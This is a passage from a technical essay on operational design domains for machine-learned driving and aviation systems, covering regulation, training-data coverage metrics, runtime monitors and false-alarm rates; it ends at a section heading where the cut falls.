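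Both duties apply only to boundaries the system can detect. The regulation uses "shall" for requirements a system must always meet and "shall aim to" for those it may sometimes miss, and boundary detection is a "shall aim to" requirement. A manufacturer may declare a boundary that the system cannot detect, provided it convinces the approval authority that this does not affect safe operation. For example, if the motorway feature's camera could not distinguish ice from a wet road, the feature would stay on when the car reached ice and the display would look normal, so the driver would have to know about the limit already.

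Drivers are supposed to get that knowledge from written or recorded material. Besides the user manual, the manufacturer must provide free information, such as a video or a website, in language that non-specialists can understand. This information must cover the system's capabilities, limitations and boundaries, and how the vehicle behaves when it reaches and exceeds those boundaries. It must not mislead customers about the level of automation. The introduction to Regulation 171 states that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material.

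While the car is moving, the system checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. At speeds above 10 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. These checks address inattention but do not detect false beliefs about the system. A driver who watches the road closely but wrongly thinks the car can manage without lane markings would pass both.

The details may still change. The United Nations (2025) has notified countries of amendments to the regulation, and an April 2026 proposal listed on the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would revise its paragraphs on system boundaries.

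### The regulation on automated driving systems

A broader regulation on automated driving systems is close to adoption but cannot take effect before 2027. The UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for it in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the vote as adoption, but participating countries can still object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth do. A parallel text is intended for countries outside this approval system, including the United States, whose road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026).

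Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping on motorway-type roads. The new regulation covers automated driving more generally, in vehicles from cars to heavy lorries, so it has fewer fixed numbers. According to the UN session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An authority would therefore judge a manufacturer's ODD mainly by the argument and evidence supporting it.

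Official guidance, still unfinished in 2026, may partly determine how much manufacturers will have to tell users about the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a spring draft that needed restructuring before a September meeting. The guidance is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements consistently and to advise them on evidence.

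Some vehicles under the new regulation may have no driver. The company that runs the fleet then needs to know their rain limit much more than passengers do, because its staff decide whether to send vehicles out when the forecast is poor.

### An ODD that leaves out the training data

A manufacturer could complete every row of the sample ODD without stating what data its system was trained on. Suppose two companies declare that ODD. One trained its camera network on motorways in six countries, at night and in rain. The other used mostly dry daytime recordings from one country. Their tables and the limits in their manuals are identical. An ODD of the kind EASA describes should at least reveal the difference during development, because the training data have to match the ODD.

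The road approach is practical because regulators can apply it to any technology and drivers get limits that mostly refer to things they can see. Performance is also tested directly. Under Regulation 157, an independent technical service checks that the sensors detect road users at least as far away as the manufacturer declared. A badly trained network could fail that test even if no one had examined its training data. But testers can try only some combinations of road, weather and traffic, and an ODD written as a list of conditions doesn't show them where the training data were sparse.

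In conditions for which the regulation sets no specific requirement, the system should do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a sensible target for approval but a poor guide to where a learned system will fail. The taxiing network, for example, had trouble with well-lit runway markings.

A manufacturer can also retrain the network in a software update without changing the ODD, and the new version may have different weak spots within the same limits. The regulation has rules for approving updates, and the data recorder must make the software version identifiable, which helps investigators. But the driver's manual could remain fully accurate while the driver's experience with the old version became a less reliable guide to the new one.

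### Do declared limits match performance on the road?

Farah, Bhusari and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis to Assess the Operational Design Domain of Lane Keeping*, compared a manufacturer's declared limits with the car's behaviour and with drivers' beliefs. Nineteen people drove a Tesla Model S with its lane-keeping system, Autosteer, on public roads in the Netherlands. Bhusari's TU Delft master's thesis, *A Methodology for the assessment of Operational Design Domain for lane keeping* (2018), describes the same tests in more detail. The drivers were aged 25 to 60 and had used lane-keeping systems before. A safety driver showed them how the system worked before the test.

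Bhusari used the owner's manual to choose four situations. A tunnel and a motorway curve were inside the ODD, and a city street without edge markings was outside. The fourth was a stretch of motorway near an exit, which the thesis places in between because the system might or might not work there. The later paper counts it as outside. Ordinary owners can hardly get a clear answer from the manual if researchers who studied it closely put the same place in two categories.

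Cameras recorded the car's position in its lane. The position varied less in the tunnel and on the curve than in the other two situations, and it varied most near the exit. On this measure, the manual's limits roughly matched the car's performance.

They matched less well on a second measure, which estimated the risk of sideways collisions by combining the probability of hitting a fixed object with the severity of the impact. The city street had the highest risk, as the manual would suggest, but the tunnel came second, ahead of the motorway exit. The car kept its lane well in the tunnel, but a concrete wall stood close to it, so any error would have been dangerous. Drivers can therefore learn from a declared ODD where the system should work without learning where a mistake would do the most harm. The measure left out other moving vehicles, and Tesla's own thresholds for acceptable performance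 were confidential, so it remained unclear whether the tunnel belonged in the ODD.

During the drive, participants also judged whether the system was inside its ODD. Bhusari reports that 68.7 percent disagreed with the manual about the city street and that 82 percent believed the street was inside the ODD. These cannot both be shares of all the drivers, because anyone who believed the street was inside also disagreed with the manual. The numbers would fit if 16 drivers gave usable answers, 11 of them disagreed with the manual, and 9 of those 11 thought the street was inside while the other 2 were unsure. The exit figures, 81.2 and 77 percent, fit the same pattern, with 13 of the 16 drivers disagreeing and 10 of those 13 believing the exit was inside.

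On that reading, 9 of 16 drivers, or 56 percent, wrongly thought the city street was within the system's limits. Because the sample is so small, the share among similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. Even a third would be worrying for a system that depends on the driver to recognise its limits.

Most drivers classified the tunnel and the curve correctly, but this is weak evidence that they knew the limits, because someone who assumed that Autosteer worked everywhere would also have got both right. Being able to switch Autosteer on in the city street may have encouraged that assumption. Bhusari recommends that the manufacturer either block it there or tell drivers more about the limits. A later section discusses blocking.

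The study covered one model of car, in two versions with the same software, on a single route. Its lane measurements had an average error of about 4 percent and a maximum error of 16 percent. Autosteer required adaptive cruise control to be on, so drivers may have been judging the two functions together. The study asked drivers what they believed but did not test whether a wrong belief delayed a takeover.

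Pilots would probably do better on a comparable test, because they train on a particular aircraft type and check limits before an approach. But the drivers in the Dutch street could see that the markings were missing, whereas a pilot cannot see a gap in a landing controller's training data.

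## How is training coverage measured, and what can an operator make of it?

Engineers can look for gaps in training data by dividing the ODD into small regions and counting the samples in each. Take the landing controller with its original six limits, before the engineers lowered the wind limit for poor visibility. They split each parameter into five ranges, so crosswind becomes 0–3 knots, 3–6 knots and so on up to 15, and runway marking becomes five types of marking. A joint cell is one choice of range for all six parameters at once. One such cell might combine a crosswind of 12–15 knots with visibility of 3,000–4,000 m, light rain, low sun, a shallow approach and basic markings. There are

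5⁶ = 15,625

joint cells, and joint coverage is the share of them that contain at least one sample.

Suppose the training set has 20,000 approaches drawn uniformly, so that each is equally likely to land in any cell. The average cell then receives 20,000 ÷ 15,625 = 1.28 approaches, but chance gives some cells several and others none. The probability that a particular cell stays empty is

(1 − 1/15,625)^20,000 ≈ e^−1.28 ≈ 0.28.

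About 28 percent of the cells (about 4,300) have no data, even though there are more approaches than cells. Reducing the empty share to 1 percent would take about 72,000 approaches. Filling every cell by random drawing would take about 160,000 on average.

Engineers can instead count combinations of two parameters at a time. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of ranges, which makes 375 pairwise cells. Each cell receives 800 approaches on average, so almost certainly none is empty. Counting three parameters at a time gives 2,500 cells with an average of 160 approaches each, and almost certainly none of these is empty either. The same dataset therefore has 100 percent pairwise coverage and 72 percent joint coverage.

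Pairwise counting is a sensible simplification if problems mostly arise when two conditions coincide, such as strong wind and haze. But it is a weak test of coverage for combinations of three or more conditions. An engineer who chose the conditions carefully could fill all 375 pairwise cells with 25 approaches, which would occupy 0.16 percent of the joint cells.

The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide each parameter. With two ranges per parameter there are 64 joint cells, and the 20,000 approaches fill them all. With ten ranges there are a million cells, and the same approaches can fill at most 2 percent of them. There is no accepted rule for how much data is enough. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that datasets sufficiently represent each operational situation, but says it is difficult to determine exactly how much data a model needs for a given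 precision. It also recommends recording data with equipment as close as possible to that used in operation. A cell full of images from a different camera may be less useful than its count suggests.

### What clustering does to the counts

Recorded approaches are not spread evenly, because most flights take place in easy conditions. Suppose 80 percent of the 20,000 approaches are in the easiest range of each parameter and 5 percent are in each of the other four, with the parameters still independent. Even the rarest pairwise cells receive 50 approaches on average, so pairwise coverage stays at 100 percent. But about 90 percent of the joint cells are now empty, while the easiest cell contains more than 5,000 approaches.

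The clustered dataset may suit an airline better than the uniform one, although it sounds much worse. If the airline's flights have the same mix of conditions as the clustered data, only about 4 percent of them will fall in an empty cell, compared with an expected 28 percent for the uniform dataset. However, those 4 percent are hard approaches, almost all with at least three parameters outside their easiest range.

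Parameters can also be related. Fog tends to form in light wind, so a set of recordings might contain no approach with both poor visibility and a strong crosswind. Pairwise counting would reveal this gap, but not one that appeared only when the sun was also low.

Repetition also clusters data. A dataset of 20,000 images might come from 200 approaches with 100 images each. If the weather and approach angle stay constant during each approach, those images occupy at most 200 joint cells, or 1.3 percent. Readers therefore need to know whether a coverage figure counts images or approaches.

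### Distance and density

Cell counts cover only the listed parameters, so they cannot reveal a gap in a parameter that nobody listed. Snow on the surrounding fields, the example of what Kaakai and colleagues call novelty, is such a gap. If the engineers added it as a seventh parameter with two values, the number of cells would double to 31,250. With no snowy images, the same dataset would have a joint coverage of 36 percent instead of 72.

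An alternative is to measure how far a new input x lies from the closest training input:

d(x) = minᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖.

Here the xᵢ are the training inputs and φ turns an input into a list of numbers. In the input space of a camera system, those numbers are the pixel values. Comparing pixels works poorly because a slight shift of the camera changes many of them without changing what the picture shows. In feature space, the numbers are the values an intermediate layer of the network computes from the image, so images that the network processes similarly lie close together. Related density measures estimate how many training samples lie near the new input, usually giving closer samples more weight.

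A picture of snow-covered fields might lie far from every training image even if snow was never on the list, but it might also lie close to some of them. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, warn that inputs with different meanings can end up close together in a network's internal representation. A network trained only on green and brown countryside may have learned to ignore the fields, in which case a snowy scene would lie close to its training images. That would be harmless if the network really does ignore the fields, but the distance alone cannot establish this.

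Engineers can also turn distance into an overall coverage figure, but the methods have drawbacks. One method draws a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. If the data came from calm, hazy approaches and windy, clear ones, the hull would include moderately windy, moderately hazy conditions even if no approach had been flown in them. Another method draws a sphere around every sample and adds up the volumes. Stefani and colleagues point out that the result is very sensitive to the radius and can exceed 100 percent.

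### Coverage when the controller practises in a simulator

For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, engineers have to count the states it visits during practice. A state includes the aircraft's position, speed and heading at one moment, along with the wind and light. The expected number of time steps that an approach spends in cell c is

Σₜ P(sₜ ∈ c | π),

where sₜ is the state at time t and π is the policy, the controller's current rule for choosing an action in each state. Engineers choose the starting conditions, but where the aircraft goes next depends on the policy. Crashes can cut short an early policy's practice near the ground, while a later one may fly so accurately that it rarely practises returning to the centreline from far away.

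In an invented example, a controller flies a million practice approaches, spread evenly over the 15,625 joint cells. Each cell receives 64, so coverage of the starting conditions is complete. If a well-trained policy lets the aircraft get more than 10 m to one side of the centreline below 100 feet only once in 1,000 approaches, the average cell contains 0.064 such approaches, and about 94 percent of cells contain none. A gust in service could then put the aircraft in a position from which the controller has never practised recovering in that weather.

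Engineers can fill this gap by starting some practice approaches from awkward positions or by adding random gusts. They should also count visits from late in training separately, because the total includes states that only the early, incompetent versions reached, and later training may have overwritten what the controller learned there. If the manufacturer retrains the controller, the new policy will visit different states and the engineers will have to count again. A pilot could not learn any of this from a table of wind and visibility, but can see a sideways offset on the instruments, so the manufacturer could address the gap by instructing pilots to take over beyond a certain distance from the centreline.

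### The DLR method and its collision-avoidance test

In its guidance, EASA calls for test data that cover the whole ODD but does not specify how to demonstrate this. Stefani and colleagues at DLR propose a procedure that reduces the number of combinations of parameter values before counting. Engineers first merge related parameters where they can, such as type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other and use this to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. Next they divide the remaining values into ranges, with finer ranges where small differences matter more to safety. Finally they check which combinations the data contain, create scenarios for the missing ones and count again, aiming for at least one data point in every remaining combination.

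They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Five variables describe an encounter: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The data came from the group's earlier projects and had 1.97 million rows.

| Encounters counted | Combinations | Combinations with data | Coverage |
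|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables in full | 55,296,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Previous advice and intruder's vertical speed reduced to one range each | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Harmless encounters also removed | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The last reduction, of about 60 percent, rests partly on simple physics. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and the intruder flies level. With τ seconds left, the two aircraft can come within 100 feet of each other vertically only if their height difference is now at most

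100 + 53.3τ feet.

With ten seconds left, the formula gives 633 feet, so the engineers do not need to test an intruder 1,000 feet above. With more than about 26 seconds left, it gives more than 1,500 feet, the largest height difference in the ODD, so it excludes nothing. A second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

Coverage fell after the reduction because the rules removed about 69 percent of the combinations that had data. The data were also heavily clustered. Spread evenly, the 1.97 million rows would have put about ten in each of the 192,000 combinations, but the combinations with data averaged roughly 300 rows each. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because nobody had designed the earlier scenarios to cover the ODD. The list of missing combinations is more useful than the coverage figure, and engineers can translate it into feet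 and seconds.

The case study supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. By far the largest cut, from 55 million combinations to 192,000, came from treating two of the five variables as fixed. A network that went wrong only when the intruder was climbing, or only after a particular piece of previous advice, could therefore pass even if every remaining combination were counted. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also debatable, because bad advice could turn one back towards the other. The method has not yet been tried on an ODD with many parameters, and it does not handle categories with no natural order, so the engineers in the landing example would have to treat runway marking separately.

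In this study, a combination counts as covered if at least one scenario exercised it. Stefani and colleagues accept that this does not show the model behaved correctly there. The study also counts scenarios that engineers ran, whereas training coverage concerns the data the model learned from. Both can be calculated the same way, but a manufacturer could test a combination thoroughly without having trained the model on it. A pilot would want to know whether a combination was tested and whether the model was trained on it, and good test results in a region with little training data would be reassuring.

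### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Its conclusions are those of the three organisations, not EASA's. Part of the project examined the data's completeness and representativeness, which mean roughly whether the data include everything in the ODD and whether they include it in realistic proportions.

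These two aims conflict. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues note in *MLEAP Final Report* that developers have to amplify rare cases for a model to learn them properly. In the landing example, adding thousands of synthetic approaches at 14 knots would fill empty cells but make strong crosswinds look much more common than they are. Galibert and colleagues also found almost no tools designed specifically to measure either property. The available methods covered classification, in which a model assigns inputs to categories, better than other tasks, so a controller that outputs steering commands is probably less well covered.

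The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes the experiments in full. One sorted 94.4 million entries from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, by distance to the intruder. The class for distances above 2,000 feet held 94.87 percent of the entries, and the class from 1,001 to 2,000 feet held none. The experimenters attributed this result to the class boundaries, which they had drawn arbitrarily for the demonstration. They declined to redraw them afterwards because the classes should come from expert knowledge of the task, not from the data.

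The published counts suggest that the third distance class is empty because of the table's spacing. They fit a table with 39 evenly represented distances, with one in each of the two closest classes, none in the third and 37 beyond 2,000 feet. Someone who saw only the zero could easily conclude that the system had no basis for responding to intruders 1,500 feet away, although the table has values for shorter and longer distances.

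Feature-space measures did little better. The MLEAP Consortium applied several to a network that finds damage in photographs of aircraft and judged the results inconclusive. Some measures could not be computed, and another changed so abruptly with the chosen radius that it was difficult to interpret. The measures had been designed for classification, so this is weak evidence against feature-space methods in general, but it suggests that a manufacturer cannot count on using an existing measure without adapting it.

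Altered copies of images, a form of synthetic data, can raise a cell's count without adding much new information. In the same set of photographs, developers had added 20 altered copies of each lightning-strike example and five of each dent. Entropy, a measure of the information in the images, rose for lightning strikes. For one type of dent, it barely rose in one version of the calculation and fell in another.

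The MLEAP Consortium concluded that developers should never rely on one method and should combine checks made before and after training. As a first step, it suggested that designers document whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness, which methods they used and why. An airline could learn more from that documentation than from a coverage figure alone, since the figure depends heavily on the method used to calculate it.

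### What a pilot can use

A pilot can act on coverage information only when it refers to something the pilot can observe or look up, such as visibility or wind. A feature-space distance of 4.7 has no unit and doesn't correspond to anything the pilot can see from the cockpit. Its scale may also change whenever the manufacturer retrains the network. Software could compute the distance from the camera image during the approach, but printing it in a manual wouldn't help the pilot.

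The table below compares three ways of telling an operator about training coverage, using a landing approach in a 14-knot crosswind, 3,200 m visibility, light rain and low sun. The comparison comes from reasoning about the landing example, not from an experiment.

| Format | What the pilot learns about this approach | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| List of limits | Every parameter is within its limit | The controller is equally dependable everywhere inside the limits |
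| Map of thinly covered combinations | Few training approaches combined this wind with this visibility | Combinations without shading are safe, and shaded ones will fail |
| Single coverage percentage | Nothing specific: 72 percent of all cells contain data | The controller has a 72 percent chance of landing successfully |

The list is the quickest to check and the easiest to remember, and pilots already work with limits like these, but it doesn't show the gap in this approach.

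A map could show crosswind on one axis and visibility on the other, with shading where data are sparse. The pilot would see shading for this approach, but only because the gap involves those two parameters. Each square combines 625 joint cells that differ in sun, rain, approach angle and markings. If a square contained 800 training approaches, all in dry weather, a pilot landing in rain would see no shading. Showing every pair of parameters would take 15 maps, too many to consult on an approach. Pilots may also read too much into the shading, because a controller can perform well between conditions it has trained on. It can also perform poorly where data are plentiful. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested made many errors even on images that resembled its training data.

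The percentage is the least useful of the three for a pilot. The same 20,000 approaches can score 100, 72 or 2 percent depending on the width of the ranges. The clustered dataset scored about 10 percent but covered about 96 percent of the flights in the example. A manufacturer could also raise the percentage by filling cells that the airline's flights never enter. The percentage is more useful to engineers who keep the ranges fixed and want to know whether new data has filled any gaps.

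A reasonable compromise for the manual would be the list of limits with two or three named exceptions, each tied to an action. One entry might read, "Crosswind above 12 knots with visibility below 4,000 m: fewer than 20 training approaches. Fly manually." A list of every empty cell would run to thousands of entries, so the manufacturer would have to choose the exceptions, using test results as well as counts. The airline has more time than the pilot, so its staff could compare the full counts with a year of weather records for each airport. They could then identify, before the winter schedule begins, which destinations regularly have conditions that the training data barely include.

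## How can a system tell that it has left its envelope?

A pilot on final approach has little time to compare the weather with the controller's limits and the few thinly covered combinations of conditions that a manual can list, but a runtime monitor can make some of these comparisons continuously. Dario and colleagues divide monitors for learned components into three types. An ODD monitor compares measured conditions, such as wind or altitude, with the declared limits. An out-of-distribution detector compares the input, such as a camera image, with the training data. The third type checks for signs of error in the network's internal values or outputs, often by checking the network's confidence in its answer.

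The table applies these types to the four cases from the landing example, using the original six limits. The entries are expectations, not test results.

| Conditions | ODD limit check | Out-of-distribution detector | Confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, covered: crosswind 6 knots, visibility 9,000 m | No warning | Occasional false alarm | Usually high confidence, and usually right |
| Inside, not covered: crosswind 14 knots, visibility 3,200 m | No warning | May warn, if it examines combinations | Confidence may or may not fall |
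| Outside, covered: crosswind 18 knots | Warns | No warning | Confidence probably stays high |
| Outside, not covered: crosswind 25 knots, heavy snow | Warns | Probably warns | Confidence may stay high when the answer is wrong |

### Turning a list of limits into a monitor

At DLR, Torens, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, generate an ODD monitor from a formal description of the ODD. An engineer first enters the ODD in a graphical tool as a tree, with branches for the environment, fixed objects and moving objects. In their drone example, altitude has a lower bound of 20 m and an upper bound of 50 m, with warning bounds at 25 and 45 m. The tool exports the tree as YAML, a text format for nested lists that both people and software can read. A converter then turns each bound into a line of RTLola, a language for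 monitoring streams of data. For the landing controller's wind limit, the result would look roughly like this:

```
input crosswind: Float64
trigger crosswind > 13.0 "crosswind upper warning bound"
trigger crosswind > 15.0 "crosswind upper bound exceeded"
```

The first line declares a stream of wind readings. Each trigger contains a condition and the message that RTLola issues when the condition is true. Engineers can run the same specification on recorded flights or build it into the aircraft's software.

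The engineer still has to match each ODD parameter to the right recorded signal by hand. The drone's ODD gives altitude in metres above the ground, but its log gives millimetres above sea level. In the published example, the limits of 20 and 50 m become 200 and 230 m, which is consistent with a ground elevation of about 180 m above sea level. If the engineer used the wrong ground elevation, the monitor would run normally but check the wrong heights.

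The converter creates a separate trigger for each bound. The landing controller's later rule, a 10-knot limit when visibility is below 4,000 m, involves two parameters, so an engineer would probably have to write that trigger by hand.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues checked their monitors on logs from real drone flights and from simulated flights of a Boeing 737, in which a script pushed the aircraft outside its limits. These checks are evidence that the ODD was converted correctly into monitors, but they do not test whether the limits are in the right place.

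### The DLR flight test

A better test of the limits is whether the learned component performs worse outside them. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, using a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. A network examined images from a downward-facing camera to find people on the landing site, represented by mannequins, so that the aircraft could abort the landing. The network did not steer the drone, so the experiment tested learned perception and not a complete learned controller.

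The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees. The team based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. In October 2022 it made twelve flights, several of them deliberately outside the limits, at heights from 10 to 80 m, at 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images. The team labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects to detect.

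| Images | Precision: share of detections that were correct | Recall: share of mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly separated easier conditions from harder ones, but the network still missed 13 percent of the mannequins inside them. It processes up to 15 images a second, so it gets several chances to find each person, although whatever hides a person in one image may well hide them in the next. The size of the improvement also depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the ODD. Torens, Jünger and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the filter would have thrown away, so the test gives no false-alarm rate.

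On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to simulate blur. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the grey tones are) and the amount of sharp edges. The first three hardly differed from those of normal images, so a monitor that used only them would probably have missed the blur. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 on the comparison flights, so a threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. The test used only one kind and strength of blur.

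Torens and colleagues also consider how this design would meet EASA's objectives. An input monitor fits the objective on checking the ODD, and they suggest several warning levels before the final limit to meet the objective on timely information. The warnings should leave a person or backup system enough time to act. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance, describes how a monitor can switch from a complex function to a simpler backup, but Torens and colleagues found that it gives only general guidance on where to set the thresholds.

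They also ask what should happen after a switch. If the learned component is never allowed to resume, one brief excursion ends its use for the flight, but if it is allowed to resume at once, control could switch back and forth repeatedly near a limit. In their design, a warning light comes on and the display counts the rejected images, in total and over the last 30 seconds. The pilot can still see the camera picture and can tell one bad image from a lasting problem. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot and did not test how pilots used the display.

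### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The DLR team considered two ways of setting an out-of-distribution threshold. One treats each property separately and rejects an image if any value is rare in the training data. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how properties vary together. For two properties, where z₁ and z₂ are their distances from the average in standard deviations and ρ is their correlation, the squared distance is

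d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

Suppose most of the landing controller's windy training approaches were in clear air and most of its hazy ones were in light wind, so that wind and visibility have a correlation of 0.8. An approach with both values 1.5 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.6 from the training average. If wind is 1.5 standard deviations above average and visibility is 1.5 below, the distance is about 4.7, because windy, hazy approaches are in a part of the envelope that training did not cover. A detector that checks one property at a time would treat the two approaches alike, since no single value is unusual.

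A controller's actions also produce a sequence of states that a detector can examine. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander whose controller had learned by reinforcement learning. It introduced nine kinds of fault and rated the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment with the fault than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows the best detector's result for six of the faults.

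| Fault | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensor readings | 0.999 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 |
| An engine command that sticks | 0.919 |
| Gradual change in how the lander moves | 0.869 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 |
| Altered motion only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Late sensor readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a moment earlier. A landing controller that received its camera images half a second late would get ordinary images of the runway, but it would be steering based on a position the aircraft had already left.

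*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks. The researchers' own detector learns which state normally follows a given state and action, and which state normally came before. It averages departures from these patterns over 20 time steps. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of the moments after a fault began, it raised false alarms on 12.8 percent of fault-free moments, the lowest rate of the fifteen. A simpler version that predicts only the next state did about as well, and the researchers recommend it.

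This approach could suit the landing controller. Even without a wind sensor, the detector could pick up an unusually strong crosswind, because the wind would push the aircraft further sideways than predicted. But the 12.8 percent figure covers only the four faults that passed the researchers' checks for a usable range of severity in every task. It excludes late readings and action-dependent changes, the two hardest faults for the lander. None of the six tasks involved an aircraft.

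### When confidence is high and wrong

A network can estimate its own error along with its answer. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway in an image and to give a standard deviation for each position. On images similar to its training data, the error estimates were close to the actual errors but slightly too small. But on unfamiliar images, such a network may be badly wrong and still give a small standard deviation, because it learned both its answers and its error estimates from the same data.

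Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check that does not assume the network's confidence is correct. It adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal. Software calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four runway corners the network located, then works out where the real corners would appear from there. If the network has put the far end of the runway in the wrong place, no aircraft position and orientation fit all four corners well, and the mismatch is large. In a test with the far end displaced by 184 m, the mismatches were clearly separate from those on normal images.

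The check still uses the network's error estimates to decide whether a mismatch is large. Four corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates' worth of information for the check. If the errors follow the assumed bell curve, the squared mismatch exceeds a threshold t by chance with probability e^(−t/2), so a 5 percent false-alarm rate requires t ≈ 6. If actual errors were 20 percent larger than the network estimates, the same threshold would give false alarms about 12.5 percent of the time.

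Errors that agree with each other can escape the check. Suppose the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size. Some aircraft position fits those corners perfectly, so the check detects no error while the aircraft lines up with the wrong runway. Comparing the estimated position with a satellite position, which does not depend on the camera, could catch this error.

### Using all three types together

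Dario and colleagues ran three monitors, one of each type, on their runway detector. Two were the approach-cone and image-property checks from the opening section. The third compared values near the network's output with those typical of correct detections. The table scales their results to 1,000 images, of which the detector got 202 wrong.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
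|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Limits | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Input properties | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, mostly different ones. But they rejected 408 images, and the network had been right about 311 of them. The network was only slightly more reliable on the remaining images than on the full set. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

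They also tested the input and internal-value monitors on artificially degraded images. In heavy fog, the input monitor caught almost every error but rejected about 95 percent of all images. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only about 16 percent of errors. Under heavy random noise, the detector was wrong on four images in five, and the internal-value monitor caught about 6 percent of those errors. A monitor that depends on the network's own calculations can therefore fail in the same conditions as the network.

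### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with good detection figures can produce mostly false alarms if the aircraft rarely leaves its envelope. Suppose 100 of 10,000 approaches are outside it. A monitor that catches 95 percent of these gives 95 true alarms. If it also gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 9,900, that adds 495. The share of alarms that are true is

95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16 percent.

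For half the alarms to be true, there could be only 95 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 95 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.96 percent. If the 12.8 percent rate from the simulated control tasks applied to whole approaches, there would be about 1,267 false alarms and only 7 percent of alarms would be true.

A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year with the 5 percent monitor would get about twelve alarms, ten of them false, and would experience a missed excursion only about once in ten years. The pilot would therefore learn from experience that alarms are usually wrong, but would have hardly any chance to learn that the monitor can miss an excursion. The absence of an alarm is much better evidence than an alarm, because only 5 of the 9,410 approaches without one are outside the envelope.

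Better preparation makes each alarm less likely to be true. If pilots checked the forecast and avoided nine out of ten approaches outside the envelope, about 10 in 10,000 approaches would still be outside it, and only about 2 percent of alarms would be true. Flying would be safer and the monitor would work as well as before, but pilots would have more reason to doubt each alarm.

False-alarm rates per image or per second are also easy to misread. A monitor that checks once a second for a minute, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check, would give a false alarm on about 5.8 percent of approaches if the checks were independent. To stay below 0.96 percent per approach, it could give a false alarm on only about one check in 6,200. Successive checks usually resemble each other, so the actual rate per approach is lower than this calculation suggests. Averaging over several seconds also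 reduces false alarms, but it delays the alarm.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) gives figures for detecting damaged drone blades, a fault in the aircraft rather than an unfamiliar input. The detector's false-alarm rate was 69.4 percent when it caught 95 percent of cases, 46.0 percent at 90 percent and 20.4 percent at 80 percent. The paper reports much better detection, between 81 and 93 percent depending on the damage, with a threshold set on healthy flights to give 5 percent false alarms. Because the two sets of figures differ so much, a buyer would need to know how each manufacturer ran its test before comparing products.

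### How people respond to false alarms and misses

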